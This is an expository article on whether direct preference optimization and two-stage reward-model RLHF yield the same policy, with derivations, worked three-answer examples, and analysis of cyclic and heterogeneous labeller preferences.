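# Direct preference optimization and reward-model reinforcement learning: when the two are equivalent and when they differ

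## The two training routes and the claim that they are equivalent

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both train a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In RLHF, the older method, developers train a second network to predict the judgements, then use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. DPO fits the language model to the judgements directly with a classification loss, without a second network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and showed that, under a common assumption about how people choose, it has the same solution as RLHF.

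The equivalence result is now textbook material. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls RLHF and DPO "two views of the same preference-to-policy problem". But the result is still disputed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence fails when the model at the start of training favours the worse answer strongly enough. Some authors count DPO as a kind of RLHF. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, use "RLHF" only for the two-stage method, which is convenient when comparing the two.

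### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Both routes start from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the answer that a person preferred. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it hard to score answers individually. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that labellers struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons are noisy too. The labellers whom OpenAI hired to train its InstructGPT models agreed with each other about 73% of the time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

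The Bradley-Terry model turns such labels into numbers. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for its quality, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A reward difference of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$, so about 731 of 1,000 labels should favour the better answer, and a difference of 3 gives 0.953. Under this model, labellers disagree more often when the two answers are closer in quality.

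The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same labels as rewards of 101 and 100. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of reward for a prompt, however many are collected. The formula also makes the strong assumption that all labellers share a single scale of quality.

### The two-stage route

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. The model therefore defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, and this distribution is called a policy. InstructGPT is a good example of how developers train one.

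1. Supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues took GPT-3 and trained it to imitate answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the point from which preference training starts and from which it should not stray too far.

2. Reward modelling. For a set of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs per ranking. The team then trained an explicit reward model: a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. Training is by maximum likelihood, meaning a search for the scores $r_\phi$ that make the observed labels most probable under Bradley-Terry. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the other and $\mathcal{D}$ for the data, the loss is

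$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A pair adds 0.313 to the loss if the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.313 if the model scores it 1 point lower.

3. Reinforcement learning. The policy now writes new answers, to some 31,000 prompts that need no human labels, and the reward model scores them. The aim is to maximise

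$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the policy produces. It is zero when the policy equals the reference and grows as the policy moves away from it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

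Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. The reference policy itself has an expected reward of 0.5 and a KL of 0, so its objective is 0.5. Putting 90% on the better answer gives an expected reward of 0.9 and a KL of 0.368, so with $\beta = 1$ the objective rises slightly to 0.532. Putting 100% on it gives a reward of 1 and a KL of 0.693, so the objective is 0.307, which is lower than the reference policy's. With $\beta = 0.1$ the same three policies score 0.5, 0.863 and 0.931, and the best policy puts nearly all its probability on the better answer.

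*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps answers varied and stops the policy from collapsing onto single high-scoring ones.

Developers need reinforcement learning for this step because text consists of discrete tokens, and a gradient cannot pass through the choice of a token. Most comparisons with DPO use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves the policy in limited steps on its own sampled answers. PPO usually also trains another network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. The main version of InstructGPT was also trained on some ordinary text prediction during this stage to protect its general abilities. The equivalence claim concerns the objective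 without that addition.

Step 3 uses new answers but doesn't require new human labels. The reward model may be trained only on old comparisons, even as the policy moves away from the answers in them. Ziegler and colleagues trained policies with and without continued label collection. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with continued collection 71% of the time. On simpler tasks of matching a style, the extra labels made no clear difference.

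### The direct route

DPO keeps the preference pairs and the reference policy and replaces steps 2 and 3 with one. Its central quantity is the implicit reward, a score that a policy $\pi_\theta$ (with adjustable parameters $\theta$) defines by itself:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big]$$

An answer has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more likely than it was under the reference policy, and a negative one if training has made it less likely. DPO puts this score where the reward model's score stood in the Bradley-Terry loss:

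$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The average is again over the preference pairs in $\mathcal{D}$. Training multiplies the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other answer's probability by some factor, and the difference inside the brackets is $\beta$ times the logarithm of that factor.

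The substitution is valid because the best policy for the KL-penalised objective determines the reward it came from, up to a constant that cancels within each pair. Lambert writes the loss in four lines of code in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Meta chose for its Llama 3 models, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the other makes the implicit rewards differ by only $0.1 \times \log 4 = 0.139$, and the loss falls to 0.626. For the predicted preference to reach 0.731, the difference must reach 1, so the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Spread over an answer of 200 tokens, that means making each token only about 5% more likely.

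Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Each pair's update is scaled by a weight that is larger the more wrong the implicit reward is about the pair. The weight starts at one half. Once the preferred answer's implicit reward is 3 higher than the other's, the weight drops below 0.05 and the pair has almost no further influence.

Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which may resemble the policy's own output less and less as training goes on. Online DPO samples two new answers from the current policy, has a judge choose between them, and applies the same loss. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version in which the judge is another language model, because asking people at every step would cost too much. The judge can also be an explicit reward model. Sampling and judging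 answers during training brings back much of the work that ordinary DPO avoids. Online DPO is still a useful control for researchers because they can change the source of the answers while keeping the loss the same.

### What the second network and the sampling cost

PPO trains two models, the policy and the critic, and keeps two frozen, the reward model and the reference policy. DPO trains only the policy and keeps only the reference policy frozen. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the memory at 18 bytes per parameter for each trained model and 2 bytes for each frozen one, so with 7-billion-parameter models PPO needs about 280 GB and DPO about 140 GB. The saving in time is larger. Generating answers takes more than 68.4% of the running time of RLHF, according to *RLHFSpec* (2025), and DPO needs no answers generated during training.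 Someone still has to generate the answers in the preference pairs, but only once, before training.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe, reports that PPO took about 28 hours on two machines (56 machine-hours), while DPO took about 4 hours on one. Their average scores were similar, although the team had not tuned PPO much.

If both routes produce the same result, the extra work of the two-stage route is wasted. There is even an argument that the two-stage route should do slightly worse. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that a reward model cannot contain more information about preferences than the pairs it was trained on, and that sampling from one's own policy adds none. Yet they also observed that the developers of the most capable models almost always used the two-stage route. Meta, however, chose DPO over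 PPO, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports. Lambert lists later models that used DPO, such as Olmo 3, but judges that it leads to a solid model rather than the best one.

### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "equivalent" to mean four different claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

The most firmly proven claim is that both routes have *the same optimum with unlimited data*. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) show that "the minimiser of the population loss is identical". The population loss is the training loss with infinitely many labels, so that the label frequencies for each pair match the true preference probabilities. The proof assumes the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward and the best policy are realizable,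 meaning that the networks can represent them. When they are not, the model class is misspecified. Both routes must also use the same $\beta$, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) makes explicit. A DPO run at 0.1 and a PPO run at 0.05 have different targets.

A more demanding claim is that the two routes give the same policy from the same finite data. Swamy and colleagues prove a version of this that holds for any number of preference pairs. Each reward function, apart from its arbitrary level, corresponds to exactly one policy, so searching for the reward that best fits the labels is the same as searching for the policy that best fits them. The proof assumes that the reward models and the policies cover the same set of reward functions, that the policy class contains the best-fitting policy, and that both optimisations run to the end. The first assumption fails for InstructGPT, whose reward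 model has 6 billion parameters and whose policies have up to 175 billion. With finite data, coverage also matters, meaning how much of the space of possible answers the pairs include, because labels alone do not determine the reward of an answer that appears in no pair.

Two methods can have the same optimal policy and still train differently. Shi and colleagues note that even with nothing misspecified, RLHF and DPO differ in their optimisation trajectories and in how fast they converge. DPO trains on the same pairs throughout, whereas PPO samples each new batch from the current policy. These differences matter because developers usually stop before training converges, so the policy they get depends on the trajectory.

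Most developers care mainly about *the same quality in practice*, measured by how often people or a judge prefer the model's answers, or by benchmark scores. In theoretical work, Shi and colleagues measure quality as the expected true reward minus the KL penalty, which is possible only where the true reward is known. Equal quality is weak evidence for the other three claims, since two policies can win equally often against a common opponent while answering most prompts differently. Unequal quality does not refute the theorems unless the experiment met their conditions.

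## Three possible answers and unlimited comparisons: the case where both routes agree

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Answer 2 has the highest reward, but the reference policy produces answer 1 more often. The labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and compare every pair of answers an unlimited number of times. Both routes can then be calculated with simple arithmetic, and they give the same policy.

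### The best policy for a known reward

In the two-stage route, unlimited comparisons give the reward model the true reward differences. What remains is to find the policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty. For one prompt, this objective is an average over the policy's answers:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

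Rafailov and colleagues solve it with a rearrangement that they take from earlier work. Define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaling:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

The number $Z(x)$, the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving the definition of $\pi^*$ for $r$ and putting the result into $J$ makes the reference policy cancel, which leaves

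$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the single best policy, and its objective value is $\beta \log Z(x)$.

In the example, the products are $0.5 \times e = 1.359$, $0.3 \times e^2 = 2.217$ and $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$. Dividing each by their sum, $Z = 3.776$, gives the optimum, about (0.360, 0.587, 0.053). Its expected reward is 1.534 and its KL from the reference policy is 0.205. The reward minus the KL is 1.329, which equals $\log Z$.

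*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference policy as a prior, the reward as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. Answer 2 has the highest reward but gets only 59% of the probability because answer 1 has a higher prior probability. A smaller $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum is (0.182, 0.808, 0.010).

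Nobody can compute this sum for a real language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{940}$ possible 200-token answers, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation. The two-stage route therefore uses reinforcement learning to approach $\pi^*$ without computing it.

### From the policy back to the reward

DPO uses the same formula in the opposite direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

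$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward of $\pi^*$. In the example, the implicit rewards of the three answers are −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329, each lower than the true reward by $\log Z = 1.329$. The partition function is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, so it drops out when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's:

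$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

For answers 2 and 1 the right-hand side is $0.671 - (-0.329) = 1$. This is exactly the true difference, with no approximation involved.

The Bradley-Terry model needs nothing but this difference, so the preference probabilities follow from the optimal policy and the reference policy alone:

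$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

A language model can compute every probability in this expression for a given answer. We get the DPO loss by replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable $\pi_\theta$ and looking for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable.

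With unlimited data, a pair with true preference probability $p$ and predicted probability $q$ contributes $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$ to the population loss, which is smallest when $q = p$. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes minimizing the whole loss as a projection, in which DPO finds the implicit reward whose predictions are closest to the true preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often labellers compared it. If some policy matches the true probability for every pair, the weights make no difference.

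In the example, labellers prefer answer 2 to answer 1 in 73.1% of comparisons, answer 1 to answer 3 in 73.1%, and answer 2 to answer 3 in 88.1%. A policy that matches these frequencies must satisfy

$$\frac{\pi(2)}{\pi(1)} = \frac{0.3}{0.5}\,e = 1.631, \qquad \frac{\pi(3)}{\pi(1)} = \frac{0.2}{0.5}\,e^{-1} = 0.147$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so $\pi(1) = 1/(1 + 1.631 + 0.147) = 0.360$, and the other two are 0.587 and 0.053. This policy is the optimum of the two-stage route. Finding it did not require computing a partition function, because a policy's probabilities already sum to 1.

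The table compares four policies by both measures, assuming that labellers compare each of the three pairs equally often.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference | Reward minus penalty (higher is better) | DPO loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.100 | 0 | 1.100 | 0.693 |
| Optimum (0.360, 0.587, 0.053) | 1.534 | 0.205 | 1.329 | 0.510 |
| Almost no answer 3 (0.380, 0.619, 0.001) | 1.618 | 0.339 | 1.279 | 0.887 |
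| Almost only answer 2 (0.005, 0.990, 0.005) | 1.985 | 1.141 | 0.844 | 1.053 |

The RLHF objective and the DPO loss have the same best policy, but they can rank other policies differently. For example, the policy that almost never gives answer 3 is better than the reference policy by the RLHF objective and worse by the DPO loss. The RLHF objective averages over the answers that the policy produces, so an answer with a probability of 0.1% has little effect. The DPO loss averages over the pairs in the data, and answer 3 appears in two thirds of them.

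### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

Comparisons leave the absolute level of reward undetermined, which raises the question of whether they also leave the best policy undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues address this by sorting rewards into classes. Their Definition 1 calls two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ equivalent if $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$ for some function $f$, so their difference may depend on the prompt but not on the answer. In the example's rewards, which Gopalan and colleagues also use, (1, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 1) are equivalent.

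By Lemma 1 of the DPO paper, equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. Answer 2 scores one point higher than answer 1 under both sets of rewards, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only that gap. The lemma also covers the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to full rankings. The DPO loss has a version for rankings too, and $Z(x)$ cancels in it the same way.

Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy (Lemma 2). Adding $f(x)$ to every reward multiplies both $Z(x)$ and every term in the closed-form solution by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, so the factor cancels. With rewards (2, 3, 1), the three products are 3.695, 6.026 and 0.544. Dividing each by their sum, 10.264, gives (0.360, 0.587, 0.053) again.

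So the optimal policy does not depend on anything the labels cannot determine. For instance, the labels don't show whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the worst answer to another, but no policy has to choose between answers to different prompts. Doubling the rewards to (2, 4, 0), however, changes both the preferences and the optimal policy, so the doubled rewards belong to another class.

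DPO considers only rewards of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but Theorem 1 shows that every class contains a reward of this form, provided that the reference policy gives every answer a positive probability and $\beta$ is above zero. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class produces it. The result stays in the class because the subtracted amount depends only on the prompt, and by the inversion formula it equals the implicit reward of $\pi^*$.

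Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each class has only one such reward. If policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ had equivalent implicit rewards, then $\pi'$ would equal $\pi$ times $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Both policies sum to 1 over all answers, so that factor must be 1 and the policies must be the same. DPO's reward in each class is the one with a partition function of 1, which in the example is (−0.329, 0.671, −1.329).

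The reference policy must give every answer a positive probability because the implicit reward divides by that probability. The two-stage route has the same limit. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) observes that its optimum never gives an answer that has zero probability under the reference policy, however good that answer is. Language models normally give every token some positive probability, so in principle they meet the condition.

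The level of reward affects training by reinforcement learning, even though it doesn't change the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues argue that without a correction for it, the gradient estimates can vary so much that learning becomes unstable. Developers correct for it with a critic or by subtracting the reward of a human-written answer, but DPO needs no such correction.

### The same agreement with a few labels

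Real datasets contain a finite number of comparisons. Suppose labellers compare answers 2 and 1 only ten times and prefer answer 2 in eight. They also compare answers 1 and 3 ten times and prefer answer 1 in six.

The reward model that makes these labels most probable scores answer 2 higher than answer 1 by $\log(8/2) = 1.386$, and answer 1 higher than answer 3 by $\log(6/4) = 0.405$. Setting the reward of answer 3 to zero gives rewards of (0.405, 1.792, 0), whose exponentials are 1.5, 6 and 1. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.75, 1.8 and 0.2, and normalizing gives an optimal policy of about (0.273, 0.655, 0.073).

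Under DPO, the policy must raise the odds of answer 2 against answer 1 by a factor of 4 relative to the reference policy, and the odds of answer 1 against answer 3 by a factor of 1.5. The only such policy is again (0.273, 0.655, 0.073). The true optimum is (0.360, 0.587, 0.053), so both routes miss it by the same amount.

Swamy and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Their Theorem 2.2 covers a simplified setting with no reference policy, in which $\beta$ is 1 and the reinforcement learning stage maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its answers. The theorem assumes exact optimisation. It also assumes that each reward model's scores equal the log-probabilities of some available policy, and that each policy's log-probabilities equal the scores of some available reward model.

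The proof has two steps:

1. The reward model and the direct policy minimise the same loss over the same set of functions. Their solutions therefore agree: the best-fitting reward of an answer is the log-probability that the best-fitting policy gives it.
2. Without a reference policy, the optimal policy for a reward is proportional to $\exp(r)$. If $r$ is the logarithm of a policy, taking the exponential gives that policy back. Reinforcement learning has nothing left to change.

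Theorem 2.3 adds the reference policy back to the loss, so it applies to DPO itself. It also assumes that the class of policies developers can train contains the policies that best fit the labels among all possible policies, both with and without the reference policy in the loss. The assumption covers both cases because the DPO solution is the reference-free solution multiplied by the reference policy and rescaled, and a limited class can contain those two policies without containing their product.

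The proofs assume for simplicity that each loss has a single minimiser. Where a loss has several, Swamy and colleagues' conclusion is that both routes have the same set of solutions, regardless of how many pairs there are or which answers they cover. Two training runs could still reach different solutions in that set.

The two routes agree because maximum likelihood is unaffected by a change of parameters. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten, the best-fitting probability of heads is 0.7 and the best-fitting odds are 7 to 3. A statistician can estimate the probability and convert it to odds, or estimate the odds directly, and get the same result. A reward function and its optimal policy are likewise two descriptions of the same thing. The two-stage route estimates the reward and converts it into a policy, while DPO estimates the policy directly.

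Neither theorem requires that real labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model. Both routes fit that model to the labels, so if it is wrong, both have the same error. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, state the equivalence for preferences that fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, then add that it holds more generally. A correct preference model guarantees that, with enough data, the policy the two routes share is also the best one under the true reward.

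### Why a reward model cannot add information

Swamy and colleagues also argue that neither a reward model nor sampling can add information about preferences. This argument doesn't depend on the form of the loss. It rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about its source. The reward model is a processed version of the preference pairs, and it also supplies the labels for newly sampled answers.

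In the example with twenty labels, someone could use the fitted rewards to simulate a million more comparisons of answers 2 and 1. Answer 2 would win about 80% of them, because that is its win probability under the fitted rewards. The true probability is 73.1%, and only more human labels could move the estimate towards it.

Swamy and colleagues point out that, given the reward model, one could in principle calculate the optimal policy by dynamic programming, without sampling any answers from the policy. In the three-answer example, this calculation takes one sum.

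The argument covers information but not computation, and information in the data may still be hard to extract. Computing a policy's implicit reward takes only a logarithm, but finding the optimal policy for a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Swamy and colleagues conclude that a one-to-one match between policies and rewards does not make both directions equally easy. The argument also assumes that the reward model learns from the same pairs as the policy. A reward model trained on additional comparisons can give the policy new information.

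I find the theory convincing if its assumptions hold. But Swamy and colleagues also measured a clear advantage for online training in summarising Reddit posts, so the assumptions deserve as much attention as the proofs.

### The assumptions behind the equivalence

1. **One reward explains the labels.** All labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same reward function. Without this, the two routes can still agree with each other, but not necessarily on the best policy.
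2. **The label frequencies are exact.** With unlimited comparisons they equal the true preference probabilities, which lie strictly between 0 and 1. The finite-data theorems drop the unlimited comparisons but still need a best-fitting reward to exist. If answer 2 had won all ten of its comparisons, no finite reward difference would have fitted best.
3. **Both routes have the same target.** They use the same reference policy, which gives every answer a positive probability, and the same $\beta$ above zero.
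4. **The comparisons connect all the answers.** They can do so through intermediate answers: in the example with twenty labels nobody compared answers 2 and 3, but their difference follows from the other two. Kim and colleagues prove that if some answers appear in no pair, the DPO loss has more than one minimiser.
5. **The models are flexible enough.** Gopalan and colleagues point out that the original derivation treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for every prompt and answer. Shi and colleagues need less: if the true reward and the optimal policy are both realizable, the two routes reach the same expected reward minus penalty. The finite-data theorems need the reward models and the policies to cover the same reward functions, and Theorem 2.3 also needs the best-fitting policies to be available.
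6. **Both routes learn from the same pairs.** The reward model has no other source of information about preferences.
7. **Optimisation is exact.** Reward modelling, reinforcement learning and DPO all reach the global optimum of their objectives.
8. **The best policy favours the preferred answer (disputed).** Yang and colleagues hold that the equivalence also requires $\pi^*$ to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher probability. The cancellation of $Z(x)$ does not use this condition. The three-answer example meets it in any case, since 0.587, 0.360 and 0.053 are in the same order as the rewards.

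## Labellers who prefer in a circle or disagree with each other

Both routes fit the Bradley-Terry model to the labels, so they produce the same policy even when that model is false. *Distortion of AI Alignment* confirms this for labellers who each have their own rewards. The quality of that policy depends on how the labels depart from the model.

### A circle of preferences

Suppose labellers prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in 80% of comparisons, and compare all three pairs equally often. Under Bradley-Terry, an 80% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of $\log 4 = 1.386$. If A's reward is that far above B's, and B's is that far above C's, then A's is 2.773 above C's, and A should win 94% of its comparisons with C rather than the 20% it actually wins.

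Those rewards have an average loss of 1.093. Equal rewards fit best, with a loss of 0.693. Raising A's reward slightly from there improves the prediction against B and worsens the one against C by the same amount, and raising B's or C's reward has the same offsetting effect. Because the loss is convex, no other rewards fit better. Predicting 80% for each pair would give a loss of 0.500, but no single reward per answer can produce those predictions.

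With equal rewards, the best policy under the KL penalty is the reference policy. DPO arrives there too. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the ratio that an ideal DPO policy would have for a pair with true preference probability $p$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

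With $\beta = 1$, the ratios of A to B, B to C and C to A would each have to grow by a factor of 4. But the product of these three ratios is 1 for every policy, so they can't all grow, and the best compromise leaves them unchanged. The formula gives the same result for $p = 0.5$, so both routes produce the same policy whether the labellers have a strong circular preference or are indifferent.

If the reference policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), as in the earlier example, the trained policy is the same. Labellers would prefer a policy that always answers C over this one in 56% of comparisons ($0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.5$). Neither route finds that improvement, although the labels contain enough information to find it.

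The result also depends on how often labellers see each pair. If they compare A and B twice as often as the other pairs, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.24 for A, −0.24 for B and 0 for C. Both methods then favour A, although nobody's preferences have changed.

### Groups of labellers who disagree

Labellers can also have different tastes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller is. Its Theorem 3.1 shows that the Bradley-Terry fit then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average probability of winning a comparison. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, uniformly sampled pairs and an unrestricted reward function. In the circle, every answer has a Borda count of 0.5, which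 is why the fitted rewards are equal.

A Borda count measures how often people prefer an answer, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for poorer students. Suppose that mentioning the grant takes 1 point from each of 80% of users and gives 10 points to each of the other 20%. The average user gains 1.2 points. But if users label by their own interest, 80% of labels go against mentioning the grant, and both direct preference optimization and reward-model reinforcement learning learn a reward that is 1.386 lower for mentioning it than for leaving it out.

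Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which the compromise answer wins. Three equally large groups give short, medium and long summaries rewards of (0, 1, 4), (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and each labeller follows Bradley-Terry with their own group's rewards. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the results are:

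| Summary | Average reward | Average win rate against the other two | Best policy for the average reward | Policy from both routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.33 | 49.8% | 0.368 | 0.332 |
| Medium | 1.00 | 50.3% | 0.264 | 0.336 |
| Long | 1.33 | 49.8% | 0.368 | 0.332 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest probability after training. A single Bradley-Terry model happens to fit the pooled labels in this example perfectly even though the groups disagree, so a good fit is not evidence that labellers share one reward.

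Shirali and colleagues prove the Borda result for DPO and note that it carries over to RLHF. They also show that the ranking is sensitive to which pairs are compared. In an example with two groups, raising one answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two answers. They also examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and found that changing how often each option appears could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of them and the top option in 136. Collecting more labels in the same proportions does not stop the ranking from depending on those proportions.

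Mixed labelling instructions have a similar effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some responses were labelled for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

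*Distortion of AI Alignment* gives bounds on the damage. Distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(s(u_1-u_2))$, so a larger $s$ means more reliable choices. Without a limit on the KL divergence, the distortion of both routes is at most

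$$\left(\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}\right)^2$$

which is 6.4 for $s = 5$. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in $s$.

In a numerical version of the case used in the proof, $s = 10$ and about 1 labeller in 2,200 gives answers P, Q and R utilities of 0, 1 and 0, while everyone else gives them 0.1, 0 and 1. Nearly all comparisons involve R. Q wins 0.050% of its comparisons with R and P wins 0.035%, so Q gets a higher fitted reward than P. If the reference policy almost never produces R and the KL limit keeps it rare, the choice is effectively between P and Q, and both routes select Q even though P's average utility is about 220 times higher.

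### What explicit reward models add when groups are known

When labellers disagree, no method can reliably tell from anonymous labels which answer has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons with hidden context do not always determine this, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous preference model. Developers therefore need some information about who gave which label.

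Shirali and colleagues consider the favourable case in which a member of every group labels every pair. Minimizing a version of the DPO loss then gives the best policy for the average reward, but this version uses only pairs on which all groups agree. When labellers follow Bradley-Terry, the odds of a unanimous vote for one answer rather than the other equal the exponential of the summed reward differences, and that sum is the average difference times the number of groups. They prove (Theorem 6.2) that with more than three groups, any direct loss that reliably yields this policy must discard the pairs on which the groups disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and answers only through the trained and reference policies.

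Explicit reward models avoid that waste. Developers can train one per group on all the labels, average the scores and relabel the pairs. This takes extra training and memory, but it doesn't require reinforcement learning, because developers can run DPO on the relabelled pairs. The theorem is a reason to use explicit reward models rather than a purely direct loss, but not a reason to prefer PPO to DPO afterwards.

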